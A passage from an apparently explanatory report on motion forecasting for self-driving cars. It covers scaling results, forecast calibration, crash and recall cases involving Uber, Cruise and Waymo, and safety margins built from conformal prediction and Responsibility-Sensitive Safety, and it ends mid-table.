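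Baniodeh and colleagues tracked the loss, which is high when a model gives little probability to what road users did. It fell roughly as a power law, so each tenfold increase in computing power cut it by a similar proportion. The exponents they report imply that the best use of ten times more computing power is to train a model about 4.3 times larger on about 2.8 times more examples. The best models had around a fiftieth as many parameters as a language model trained with the same computing power. The researchers suggest that forecasting models need more data to learn uncommon kinds of driving, because so much of the data shows cars going straight.

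The improvement also slowed slightly at the top of the range, and a formula with a floor fitted the results better:

L(C) = a × C^b + L∞

C is the computing power, b is negative, and L∞ is the loss that would remain however large C became. The researchers think this remaining loss is more likely to come from their limited data, overlap between training examples and the few details the models receive about each scene than from the real unpredictability of road users.

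Baniodeh and colleagues then tested the forecasting models as drivers. After a short extra round of training, each model took a planned route as input and drove a simulated car for 30 seconds. Every tenth of a second, it sampled 128 possible paths and followed one close to the average of the rest, with a bonus for making progress. Models with more training had fewer failures. Earlier studies had often found that better forecasts didn't lead to better driving. Baniodeh and colleagues attribute this to comparing models of very different designs, whereas their own models differed only in scale.

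A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or if it travelled much further or much less far than the human driver had. Two of these three criteria measure how well the model imitates a person, which is what it was trained to do. The results are therefore good evidence that better forecasters imitate human driving better in simulation, but less direct evidence that they drive more safely.

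Progress on the public leaderboard has been uneven. *Parallel ModeSeq* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) won the 2025 interaction challenge. It produces its six joint forecasts directly, without sampling and grouping. *IMPACT* (Sun, Yue and colleagues, 2025) came second.

| System | Miss rate | Average error of closest forecast | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MotionLM (2023) | 41.2% | 0.89 m | 0.218 |
| Parallel ModeSeq (2025) | 37.8% | 0.77 m | 0.295 |
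| IMPACT (2025) | 43.2% | 0.97 m | 0.266 |
| Waymo's simple baseline (2025 leaderboard) | 77.5% | 1.91 m | 0.065 |

Waymo changed its metrics in 2024, according to its *Interaction Prediction* page, so the 2023 figures aren't strictly comparable with the others. The order within 2025 also depends on the measure. A system called RMP-YOLO had a lower miss rate and a smaller error than IMPACT but finished behind it, because Waymo ranks entries by soft mAP. Waymo held no formal challenges in 2026, according to its *Challenges* page, but it has kept the leaderboards open.

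None of these results describes the software running in a passenger's robotaxi. Baniodeh and colleagues argue that their models are small enough for gains in training to carry over to a car's onboard computer, but they studied research models, not Waymo's deployed software.

### When the car no longer writes down a forecast

Forecasting is a separate task in what engineers call modular driving, where one part of the software detects road users, another predicts their paths, and a third plans the car's own. *WOD-E2E* (2025), which introduces a Waymo dataset of rare driving situations, describes this design as easier to interpret. After a near miss, an auditor can check whether the software failed to detect the pedestrian, or detected her but predicted only a 2% chance that she would step out.

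Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving* page describes the alternative, end-to-end driving, in which a system may learn to turn raw sensor data directly into driving actions. Such a system needn't produce a forecast of what other people will do. Without one, an observer can still see from the planned path where the car is headed, but not how the system predicted a pedestrian would move.

Engineers can make an end-to-end system produce forecasts as well. Baniodeh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues of models that learn to predict other road users' motion and to plan in the same network. A forecast from such a model is useful to an auditor only if the plan depends on it. If the planner can use other information inside the network, the car might display a sensible forecast and act on something else. An engineer could test this by changing the forecast and checking whether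 the plan changes.

A modular system can lose its forecasts too. Baniodeh and colleagues first trained models to predict the movements of eight road users, in a form that anyone could plot on a map. When they adapted these models to drive, they trained them to output only the self-driving car's path.

### Human drivers and automated ones

The models that forecast traffic learn mostly from human drivers. The survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out that they can't assume drivers obey the law, because people speed, cross solid lines, ignore stop signs and sometimes run red lights. As more of the surrounding cars drive themselves, a model trained on human habits might predict that an automated car will roll through a stop sign when it will stop completely, or fail to predict that it will halt in the middle of a lane because its software has low confidence. This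 would be the same problem that made ToMnet's forecasts worse for agents from outside its training population.

Baniodeh and colleagues report separate results for the "AV", or autonomous vehicle, and find it easier to predict than other cars. But a human safety driver was driving it in all of their data, and they excluded every mile that Waymo's software drove, even in part, so the result does not show how predictable the software is. They attribute the AV's predictability to better measurements, since a car can measure its own position precisely and without interruption.

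They also trained models only on other road users, then tested how well the models predicted the Waymo car. The models did reasonably well, with ten miles of data on other road users about as useful as two or three miles of recordings that included the Waymo car's own driving. This suggests that what a model learns from ordinary motorists carries over to Waymo's safety drivers, who are also human. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is flawed because all the recordings came from Waymo's own cars, so the models learned from traffic around a Waymo car.

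A proper comparison would score one forecaster separately on human-driven and automated cars in matched situations, such as the same junction with the same gaps in traffic. Neither the public dataset's metrics nor Baniodeh and colleagues' results make that split. The forecaster's inputs include a vehicle's position, size, heading and speed, but not who or what is driving, so it would have to recognise automated driving from the way the car moves over a second, or even five seconds, of history.

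Automated cars might well be easier to predict than people, since thousands of them can share one policy. A forecaster could learn that policy from a fleet's past behaviour, but would have to learn it again after a major software update.

### Making forecasts readable

A forecast path on a map shows where a road user is expected to go, but not why. IMPACT partly adds a reason by also predicting, for each possible future, how the other road users will behave towards the one it is forecasting. It labels them "yielding", "overtaking", "ignored" or "nearby", uses the labels to select those that matter, and drops the rest before it draws the path. The labels are attributed intentions in the modest sense, because a program assigned the training labels from recorded movements. The winning system didn't use intentions, and Sun and colleagues report only IMPACT's overall scores and some example scenes,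 with no results for a version without the labels, so the results don't show whether intentions improved the forecasts.

Nowara, Manzour and Elias (2026) take a simpler approach in *A Semantic Knowledge Graph Construction Pipeline for Vehicle Intention Prediction in nuScenes*. They turn recordings into plain statements that a forecaster could use and an auditor could search, but make no forecasts themselves. Each statement records whether a road user is approaching or receding, which of eight zones around the car it is in, or how soon the two would collide at their current closing speed. In one scene, a car 19 metres ahead is getting closer at 6.4 metres a second, so the time to collision is 3 seconds and the risk is "high". The risk is still "high" half a second later, then falls to "medium", and the label disappears as the gap stops closing.

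The statements are easy to read, but they give less information about intention than the title suggests. "Approaching" means only that the distance has shrunk by at least half a metre since the previous frame, so a parked car gets the same label when the self-driving car drives towards it. Nowara and colleagues report that the motion labels were 92.5% consistent over time, but this doesn't measure how well the labels predict anyone's next move. They tested the method on only 404 frames.

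Carrasco Limeros, Majchrowska and colleagues (2023), in *Towards explainable motion prediction using heterogeneous graph representations*, study what influences the forecasts of their own model, which represents a scene as a graph of vehicles, pedestrians and lanes. They look at how much attention the network gives each of these, and use GNNExplainer to find the parts of the graph that matter most to a forecast. They also hide a lane, alter a track or remove a pedestrian to see how this affects the forecast.

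Changing the scene gives an auditor the most direct evidence of what a forecast depends on. A network can attend to a pedestrian who makes no difference to its forecast, but if removing her leaves the forecast unchanged, it didn't depend on her. The auditor only needs to be able to feed the network scenes, not to understand how it works. Such tests have exposed serious faults. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Bahari and colleagues made realistic changes to scenes that caused leading forecasting models to predict that cars would leave the road. In another study, small changes to a vehicle's track increased forecasting errors enough to make a self-driving car brake hard unnecessarily.

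### Whether the probabilities can be believed

A planner that brakes for a 30% risk and ignores a 1% risk relies on those numbers being right. Ettinger and colleagues use "calibration" loosely when they say that mAP measures the quality of "confidence score calibration". According to Waymo's challenge rules, only the order of the scores counts, and a forecaster's six scores don't have to add up to one. If a forecaster halved all its scores, so that every 90% became 45%, its mAP wouldn't change, even though at most one of the two sets of scores could be calibrated in the strict sense.

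Competitors optimise for the leaderboard's metrics. Zhou and colleagues added a training term that pushes the score of a correct forecast above the scores of incorrect ones, and they describe the result as better calibrated. The term probably helped them win, but it teaches the system to rank its forecasts, not to state accurate probabilities.

These forecasts are probably also overconfident. If a system's six probabilities add up to 100%, it leaves no probability for any other outcome, yet even the 2025 winner had no matching forecast in 38% of cases. MotionLM's sampling adds to the problem because at each step it discards the least likely tokens, which together hold up to 5% of the probability. Seff and colleagues found that this improved the samples overall. But it may well rule out a sudden swerve or an emergency stop, which would then never appear, however many samples the system drew.

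Engineers should check a forecaster's calibration separately for different situations, as *Scenario-based Evaluation of Prediction Models for Automated Vehicles* (2022) recommends for accuracy. A forecaster that is highly accurate on average can pass current tests and still fail in the scenes that matter. In an invented example, a system gives a probability of 80% to each of 1,000 forecasts, 900 about cars on open road and 100 about cars at crossings. If 765 of the first group and 35 of the second come true, the total is 800 and the system looks perfectly calibrated, even though its forecasts at crossings come true only 35% of the time.

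## Crashes and violations on public roads

Bad forecasts by self-driving cars played a part in a fatal crash in 2018, three minor collisions in 2023 and a series of illegal passes of school buses in 2025, all on public roads in the United States. Each case led to an official report or a recall filing, so outsiders know far more than usual about what the software detected and forecast.

### A pedestrian in Tempe

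On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into an automated test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 70 km/h, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data from Uber. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

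Uber's software classified each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other". To forecast the object's path, it combined the typical goal of that class with the object's tracking history (the positions where the sensors had already detected it). For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the typical goal was to continue along the lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software started a new history without the earlier positions.

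| Seconds before impact | Classification | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
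| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

The woman was walking across the road from left to right. Each time the software reclassified her, it had her current position but no earlier one to compare it with, so it couldn't determine which way she was going. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her on the right. That would have worked if she had stood still, but she kept walking, and 0.3 seconds later the plan was no longer possible.

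Keeping her history might not have been enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds the software had a short history but still forecast that she would travel along the lane, because it assumed vehicles and bicycles do. It could forecast a crossing away from a crosswalk only for someone it had classified continuously as a pedestrian. It never classified her as one, which the NTSB attributes to a design that made no allowance for jaywalkers. In terms of Bayes' rule, the software returned to its prior whenever the classification changed, and the prior did not include what she was doing. A few seconds of uninterrupted sideways movement would presumably have outweighed the software's wrong assumption about where she was going.

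By the time the software forecast a collision, the car was about 22 metres from the woman, judging by its recorded speeds, and couldn't stop within the braking limits that Uber had set. The software then held off braking for one second without warning the operator. Uber had built in this delay, called action suppression, to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. When the delay ended, the permitted braking still couldn't prevent the collision, so the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman 0.2 seconds later, at about 63 km/h.

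A correct forecast slightly earlier would have let the car stop in time. When the software first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away. By the same rough arithmetic, it could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding Uber's braking limits.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. She looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash, and the NTSB thought that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. It also blamed Uber for inadequately assessing risks and supervising operators. Uber's design switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the automated system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

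After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's history when the object's classification changed. Uber also let the car brake as hard as its limits permitted when it could reduce the severity of a collision but not prevent it, and made Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking available during automated driving.

Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times before the crash. An observer with recordings of every trip could have predicted an ordinary trip very well, but she would have needed recordings of people pushing bicycles across the road between crosswalks to predict this one.

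### A jointed bus in San Francisco

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi unit, ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus. The collision moderately damaged the car and injured no one (Claims Journal, 2023). The bus was articulated, with two rigid sections connected by a joint.

According to Cruise's recall filing, quoted by InsideEVs, the bus pulled out from a stop in front of the car, which at first detected both the front and rear sections of the bus. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front section from the car. The bus then slowed. Cruise's software was still relying on how it expected the hidden front section to behave, so it forecast that the bus would keep moving forward, and the car braked too late.

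The front and rear sections of an articulated bus can turn relative to each other but can't separate, so if the rear is slowing down, the front must be too. According to the filing's description, which The Brake Report also quotes, Cruise's software could assume that the front was still moving and that the rear would therefore move with it, even if the bus was slowing. The car could see only the rear section, but the software's assumption about the front took precedence over that observation.

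Even a short delay in braking can cause a collision at close range. Suppose a car is 10 metres behind a bus and both are moving at 8 metres a second. If the car starts braking 1.5 seconds after the bus, and brakes no harder, it needs at least 12 metres more than the bus to stop, so it hits the bus.

Uber's software discarded observations it needed, while Cruise's kept using a prediction after a new observation contradicted it. Software should usually keep track of hidden objects, because a car that lost track of a cyclist as soon as she went behind a van would be dangerous. But it should treat its estimate of a hidden object as less certain as time passes, and should update that estimate using anything still in view that is connected to the object.

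Cruise updated the software in its cars two days after the collision and later recalled the software in 300 vehicles. In its filing, Cruise called the collision an "anomalous occurrence" and said it arose in rare circumstances. Articulated buses are common in San Francisco, but it is rare for the front section to disappear from view and the bus to brake close to the car within a few seconds. A fleet could have driven behind such buses thousands of times without recording that combination.

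### A badly towed pickup in Phoenix

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a backwards-facing pickup truck. According to Waymo (2024), the pickup was improperly towed and stayed at an angle across a centre turn lane and a traffic lane. A Waymo car behind the pickup hit it. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup (Highways News, *Waymo issues driverless recall after double collision with lorry*). Neither car had passengers, nobody was hurt and the damage was minor.

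Waymo said its software predicted the pickup's movement incorrectly because the pickup and the tow truck persistently pointed in different directions. Nearly all vehicles on the road travel roughly the way they face, and forecasters learn this from recordings. A forecaster that treated this pickup as an ordinary vehicle could have expected it to drive away in the direction it was facing, and one that recognised it as a load on a tow truck could have expected it to follow in line, but the pickup did neither.

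The second car evidently got no benefit from the first one's collision. If two human drivers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of misjudging such a load, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both misjudge it is one in a million. Two cars with the same software and the same individual error rate are likely to make the same mistake in the same situation, so the chance that both fail is close to 1 in 1,000.

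This makes the second collision much easier to forecast than the first. Someone who had seen the first could have warned that any other Waymo car catching up with the tow truck might well hit the pickup. An auditor who counts the collisions separately in a crash total should also take into account that both came from one flaw, which every car running that software presumably shared.

Waymo began installing a fix on 20 December and recalled the software in up to 444 vehicles the following February. Waymo describes the recall notice as a way to tell the public about an update it had already started to deploy. Such a recall doesn't involve taking cars to a workshop.

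### School buses in Austin

Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus showing its stop signals. In Austin, people outside Waymo documented its cars breaking this law. The school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A contractor screens the footage for likely violations, and the district's police review them before sending the vehicle's owner a citation.

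In September 2025, a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The incident prompted the Austin school district to start looking for driverless cars in its own footage, and it found a pattern of Waymo cars passing its buses that none of its bus drivers had reported, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation into the Atlanta incident on 17 October. NHTSA's opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), notes that the fleet had driven 100 million miles and was adding about 2 million a week. The agency correctly inferred from the incident and this mileage that similar incidents had probably happened already.

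Waymo gave the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release of 20 August 2025, deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph and then continued past a bus whose stop arm was still out.

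A parent on the pavement would have seen only that a car slowed or stopped for the bus and then drove past it. The district's transport director thought the cars were treating school buses like stop signs. If Waymo's account is correct, that guess was wrong about why the cars drove on, but it would have been a good guide to what they would do next.

Waymo installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. It told the district on 5 November that updates were in place. On 20 November the district's lawyer replied that five violations had followed, and demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. By then the district had documented 19 violations since the start of the school year. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo refused to suspend service and said the updated cars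 were better than human drivers in these situations. On 10 December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

Some cars didn't receive the fix until 17 November, so the five violations in the lawyer's letter don't show that it failed. Later violations are harder to explain by this delay. The district reported one on 1 December, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists more on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the total to 24. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for four hours of tests with two Waymo cars.

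These counts don't show how much the fix helped. Nineteen violations in about 13 weeks of school is roughly three every two weeks. Allowing for holidays, there were four or five weeks of school between 20 November and 12 January, so about six more violations would be expected at the old rate. The cameras recorded five, which is consistent with a fix that did nothing or one that halved the rate. The district had good evidence that the problem wasn't solved, but not enough to confirm or refute Waymo's claim of "material improvement".

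### What the cameras left out

The contractor forwards only likely violations, so the district's count leaves out every time a Waymo car stopped and waited properly. Without those, nobody can calculate the probability that a car will pass a given bus. Waymo says that its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week, according to Education Week (2026). If so, the probability at any one stop was small. In the autumn of 2025, an observer could have forecast with some confidence that a Waymo car would pass a school bus somewhere in Austin within the next two weeks. The best forecast for any one car approaching a bus was still that it would wait, but a child shouldn't have relied on that forecast to cross the road, because a mistake could have been fatal.

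Human drivers are also cited for passing school buses. Waymo received 24 of the more than 7,000 citations the district had issued, or about a third of one percent, but that figure is of little use without knowing how much of the traffic around the buses was Waymo's. Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, said that about 98% of those cited in the first semester didn't receive a second citation, whereas Waymo kept getting them.

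Pickford's comparison is weaker than it sounds. If 7,000 citations were spread randomly across half a million drivers, over 99% of those cited would get only one, even if they ignored it. Waymo's citations all go to one owner with many cars. But his point has some merit, because a company can correct every car at once, so the district could reasonably expect violations to stop after a fix.

The cameras also couldn't show why a car had passed a bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on the incident of 12 January. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then sent a remote human assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the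 bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

From the bus, this would have looked much like the autumn violations. But a person made the immediate mistake, and correcting how the software predicts what buses will do wouldn't have prevented it. The "agent" the district was observing combined software and remote staff. In its filing, Waymo linked only 12 citations to the defect in the August release, all from 25 September to 14 November, so some of the 19 violations the district had counted by then may have had other causes.

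The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January 2026. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the fix had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that, according to NHTSA, most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Of Austin's first 24 incidents, 19 happened before 20 November 2025, so NHTSA must be counting incidents from later months or other places.

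Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That period includes about 20 weeks of school, so at the winter rate of roughly one a week, Austin alone would have issued about 20 citations. If the bus cameras were still running and the cars still drove at those times of day, the cars' behaviour has almost certainly improved. It is less clear which change caused the improvement, and violations could still have occurred where buses have no cameras.

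### How often these fleets crash

Four cases chosen because something went wrong can't show how often these cars fail. For Uber, the NTSB lists 37 other crashes and incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, and 25 of those were rear-end collisions. The test cars may have done nothing wrong, or they may have braked unexpectedly. The count can't be compared with human drivers' crash rates without the number of miles driven. Cruise's recall filing lists one collision from the forecasting error, which also isn't enough to calculate a crash rate.

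The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* reports a Waymo spokesperson's claim that its cars crash and injure pedestrians at a rate 12 times lower than human benchmarks, a reduction of about 92%. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, from November 2026, gives the company's figure of 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries. These are Waymo's own claims, and they depend on which human drivers, roads and crash reports the company uses for comparison. If they are even roughly right, someone choosing between a Waymo and an average human driver should give them far more weight than the collisions with the pickup.

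An average over all driving is still poor evidence about one situation. None of the 24 school-bus passes in Austin caused a collision, but even if each had carried a 10% risk of hitting someone, there would have been an 8% chance of no collisions. The true risk was probably much lower because, as Waymo noted in its filing, the cars could still detect pedestrians. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA is investigating that crash separately.

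A fleet's average crash rate also rises slowly after a bad update. Suppose a fleet has driven 100 million miles when a new release doubles its crash rate. After eight weeks at 2 million miles a week, the average over all its miles has risen by only about 14%.

### Rare objects, lost history and changing software

Mileage is a poor guide to how a car will handle rare situations. A situation that a fleet meets once in 10 million miles on average has a 37% chance of not appearing in a record of that length. Waymo had driven a little over 10 million miles when it recalled its software over the pickup. Testers can stage a rare situation sooner than a fleet is likely to meet it, but they have to think of it first. In the Cruise case, they would have had to think of a familiar bus braking at the wrong moment.

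Lost history is a particular problem for people who use Dennett's method, because a car can detect something and then discard the data. A bystander in Tempe who had watched the woman walk steadily across the road would naturally have assumed that a car with lidar, radar and cameras also knew which way she was going, and would have expected it to slow down.

Software changes can make even a good record misleading. According to Waymo, the school-bus behaviour appeared only with the August release, although the feature that avoids blocking priority vehicles was older. Someone with recordings of earlier Waymo cars waiting properly at school buses would therefore have forecast that they would keep waiting. Waymo described the change in a December filing, after it had already replaced that release. The fix also made the bad record from the autumn an uncertain guide to how the cars would behave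 next.

An observer who knew the release dates could separate the recordings by software version, but she would then have much less evidence about each. The August release was in wide use for only about eight weeks. Recordings of the current version alone may contain no examples of the situation she cares about. Combining all the versions would give her a longer record, but it would be partly out of date.

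Waymo has since recalled its software twice more. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (May 2026) concerns cars that might slow down but not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads. A June filing with NHTSA concerns construction zones on freeways. Neither recall is obviously related to school buses, but the August release had shown that changing how cars predict other road users can affect whether they wait for a school bus. The company can look for such side effects before a release by running old recordings through the new software, while outsiders usually have to wait for the release and watch the cars again.

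## Safety margins for uncertain forecasts

Cruise's car hit the bus because its software acted on a wrong forecast. A margin for error can prevent such collisions, and engineers have two main ways to decide how large it should be. They can measure how wrong past forecasts were and keep the car at least that far from people's predicted positions. Or they can define what other road users might reasonably do and design the car to avoid a collision as long as others stay within those limits.

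### A radius from past errors

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a forecaster's past errors to calculate a region that should contain the real outcome with a chosen probability. It works with any forecaster, however opaque, because it needs only the forecasts and the actual outcomes. In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022), Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues used it to steer a simulated robot and a simulated car around pedestrians.

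Suppose an engineer has recordings of 99 pedestrians that the forecaster didn't train on. For each one, she measures the distance between the forecast position one second ahead and the real position, then sorts the 99 errors from smallest to largest. If she has k past errors and will accept a failure rate of δ, she uses the error with rank

p = (k + 1) × (1 − δ), rounded up

With 99 errors and a failure rate of 10%, she takes the 90th smallest error, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that error is 0.8 metres, she draws a circle with a radius of 0.8 metres around the next pedestrian's forecast position.

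If the new pedestrian resembles the old ones, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 errors. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the pedestrian is inside the circle. The engineer doesn't have to assume anything about how the errors are distributed, and the 90% chance holds even for a bad forecaster, though the circle will be large.

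A car has to stay clear of people for a whole manoeuvre, though, and if each of ten time steps has a 10% chance of failure, the chance that at least one fails may be far above 10%. Lindemann and colleagues divide the permitted 10% equally among the steps, so each gets 1%. That makes p 99, and the engineer has to use the largest of her 99 errors at every step. One freak recording can then set the radius. With only 98 recordings, p would still be 99, which is more than the number of errors, so the method would give no finite radius. Twenty steps would require at least 199 recordings.

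Dividing the failure rate among the steps like this is cautious because it adds their failure rates as if no two steps ever failed together. Steps often do fail together, since a pedestrian who turns unexpectedly will be away from the predicted position at later steps too.

The engineer could instead score each recording by its worst error over all ten steps. The 90th smallest of the 99 scores is then a radius that holds for all ten steps at once with 90% probability. She can disregard the nine worst recordings, whereas dividing the failure rate lets her disregard none. But the radius is the same at every step, so it is larger than necessary at the start, when forecasts are most accurate. She can fix this by first dividing each error by the typical error for that step, calculated from separate recordings. If the typical error is 0.1 metres at the first step and 1 metre at the tenth, and the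 90th smallest score is now 1.8, the radius grows from 0.18 to 1.8 metres.

### Planning around the circles

The planner adds each circle's radius to its normal safety distance. If the car must stay at least 0.5 metres from a pedestrian and the radius is 0.8 metres, the planner keeps the car's path at least 1.3 metres from the forecast position. As long as the pedestrian is inside the circle, the real gap is at least 0.5 metres.

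Lindemann and colleagues' planner makes new forecasts and a new plan at each step and carries out only the plan's first action, so it never has to rely on an old forecast of a distant moment. In their test with a robot and three pedestrians, this replanning reduced the average penalty for the robot's path, which rose with speed and indirectly with distance, from 414 to 367.

Lindemann and colleagues prove that such a planner keeps its safety distance for the whole trip with the chosen probability, provided it can find a suitable plan at every step. It may not find one, because large circles can block every route, which roboticists call the robot freezing problem. When they tried to plan the simulated car's entire 30-second drive in advance, no plan met the constraints.

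The robot test used a 5% allowable failure rate over 20 steps and 2,000 past errors for each step, so each circle's radius was the fifth largest error. All the pedestrians stayed inside their circles throughout 498 of 500 test cases, or 99.6%. The method guaranteed only 95%, so the circles were evidently larger than necessary.

The simulated car then crossed a junction with four pedestrians 100 times, and came too close to someone once. Lindemann and colleagues say this confirms their theorem, which allowed five failures. But the theorem doesn't cover the car they tested, because they departed from it in three ways. They divided the failure rate among 30 steps although the drive had 60, because they had a limited number of recordings. For each lead time, they used the smallest radius they had calculated at any point in the drive. They also let the planner violate the safety constraint when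 it would otherwise have had no plan. The test does suggest that the method works well in this simulation.

A 5% failure rate per drive would also be far too high on a real road, even though a pedestrian who leaves the circle won't necessarily be hit. To promise a failure rate of one in a million for a single step, the engineer would need at least 999,999 recordings. The promised rate, like a calibration figure, is an average over all the recorded situations, so a 90% circle could still fail most of the time at crossings. She can calculate a separate radius for crossings, but she'll have fewer recordings to base it on.

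### When the car changes how people behave

The ranking argument assumes that the new case resembles the old ones, but it may not if the car's driving changes how pedestrians walk. Lindemann and colleagues assume that the car has no such effect. They think this is approximately true if the car drives conservatively, but acknowledge that it can be false, for instance when a robot gets too close to someone. Their tests couldn't show how much this matters, because the pedestrians followed paths collected in advance.

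Suppose the engineer's recordings come from cars that rarely gave way, so people usually waited for them. Her new planner keeps its distance and slows early. People notice and start stepping out in front of the car, while the forecaster still predicts that they will wait. The errors grow, so she increases the radius. This makes the car more cautious, and even more people step out.

*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) addresses endogenous distribution shift, in which the car itself changes how people around it behave. It proposes calibrating in rounds, adapting the car's controller to the changed behaviour each time, and gives conditions under which the process converges. In simulations with two or three interacting agents, success rates were up to 9.6% better than with other conformal methods. Until the process converges, the safety radius reflects how people responded to an earlier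 version of the car, so the early rounds would presumably have to take place in simulation or with a safety driver.

Another remedy is robust conformal prediction, which uses a larger radius so that the guarantee still holds after any change up to a certain size. Suppose the change could make any event at most five percentage points more likely. An engineer who wants a failure rate of 10% then calibrates for 5% and takes the 95th smallest of her 99 errors. If the change could be as large as ten points, she would have to calibrate for 0%, which no finite radius can guarantee.

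Lindemann and colleagues suggested this approach but didn't test it. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) combines it with repeated changes to the car's policy. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies it when conditions on the road differ from the training data, which may be due to traffic density, visibility, social norms or how road users affect each other. In each case, somebody has to decide how large a change to allow for, and they can't work that out from recordings made before the change.

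### How far to stay behind the car in front

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who work at Mobileye, a developer of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, doubt that statistics alone could prove a car safe. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), they aim for at most one fatality per billion hours of driving. They estimate that demonstrating this would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

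"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" proposes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules based on the legal duty to take reasonable care. A driver who guarded against everything that other people could physically do would never be able to drive anywhere, so the law lets her make reasonable assumptions about the worst they will do. RSS expresses those assumptions as numbers. Its five rules are: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, be careful where you can't see far, and avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

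The first rule gives a minimum following distance. In the worst case, the car in front brakes as hard as the rule allows for, and the car behind speeds up until it responds, then brakes only as hard as the rule requires. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres a second (72 km/h). The car behind takes 0.5 seconds to respond, might accelerate at 3 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². The car in front brakes at 8 m/s².

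During its response time, the car behind covers 20 × 0.5 metres, plus ½ × 3 × 0.5² metres because it is accelerating, which makes 10.4 metres. It is now travelling at 21.5 metres a second. A car that brakes steadily from speed v at a rate b stops in v² / 2b, so it needs another 21.5² / 8, or 57.8 metres. The car in front stops in 20² / 16, or 25 metres. The car behind therefore travels 68.2 metres and the car in front 25, so the gap has to be at least 43.2 metres. In general,

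d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's acceleration, b is its braking and B is the front car's braking. If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. Comparing the stopping points is enough because, in this worst case, the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped.

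The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Minimum gap at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| As above | 43 m |
| Car in front might brake at 10 m/s² | 48 m |
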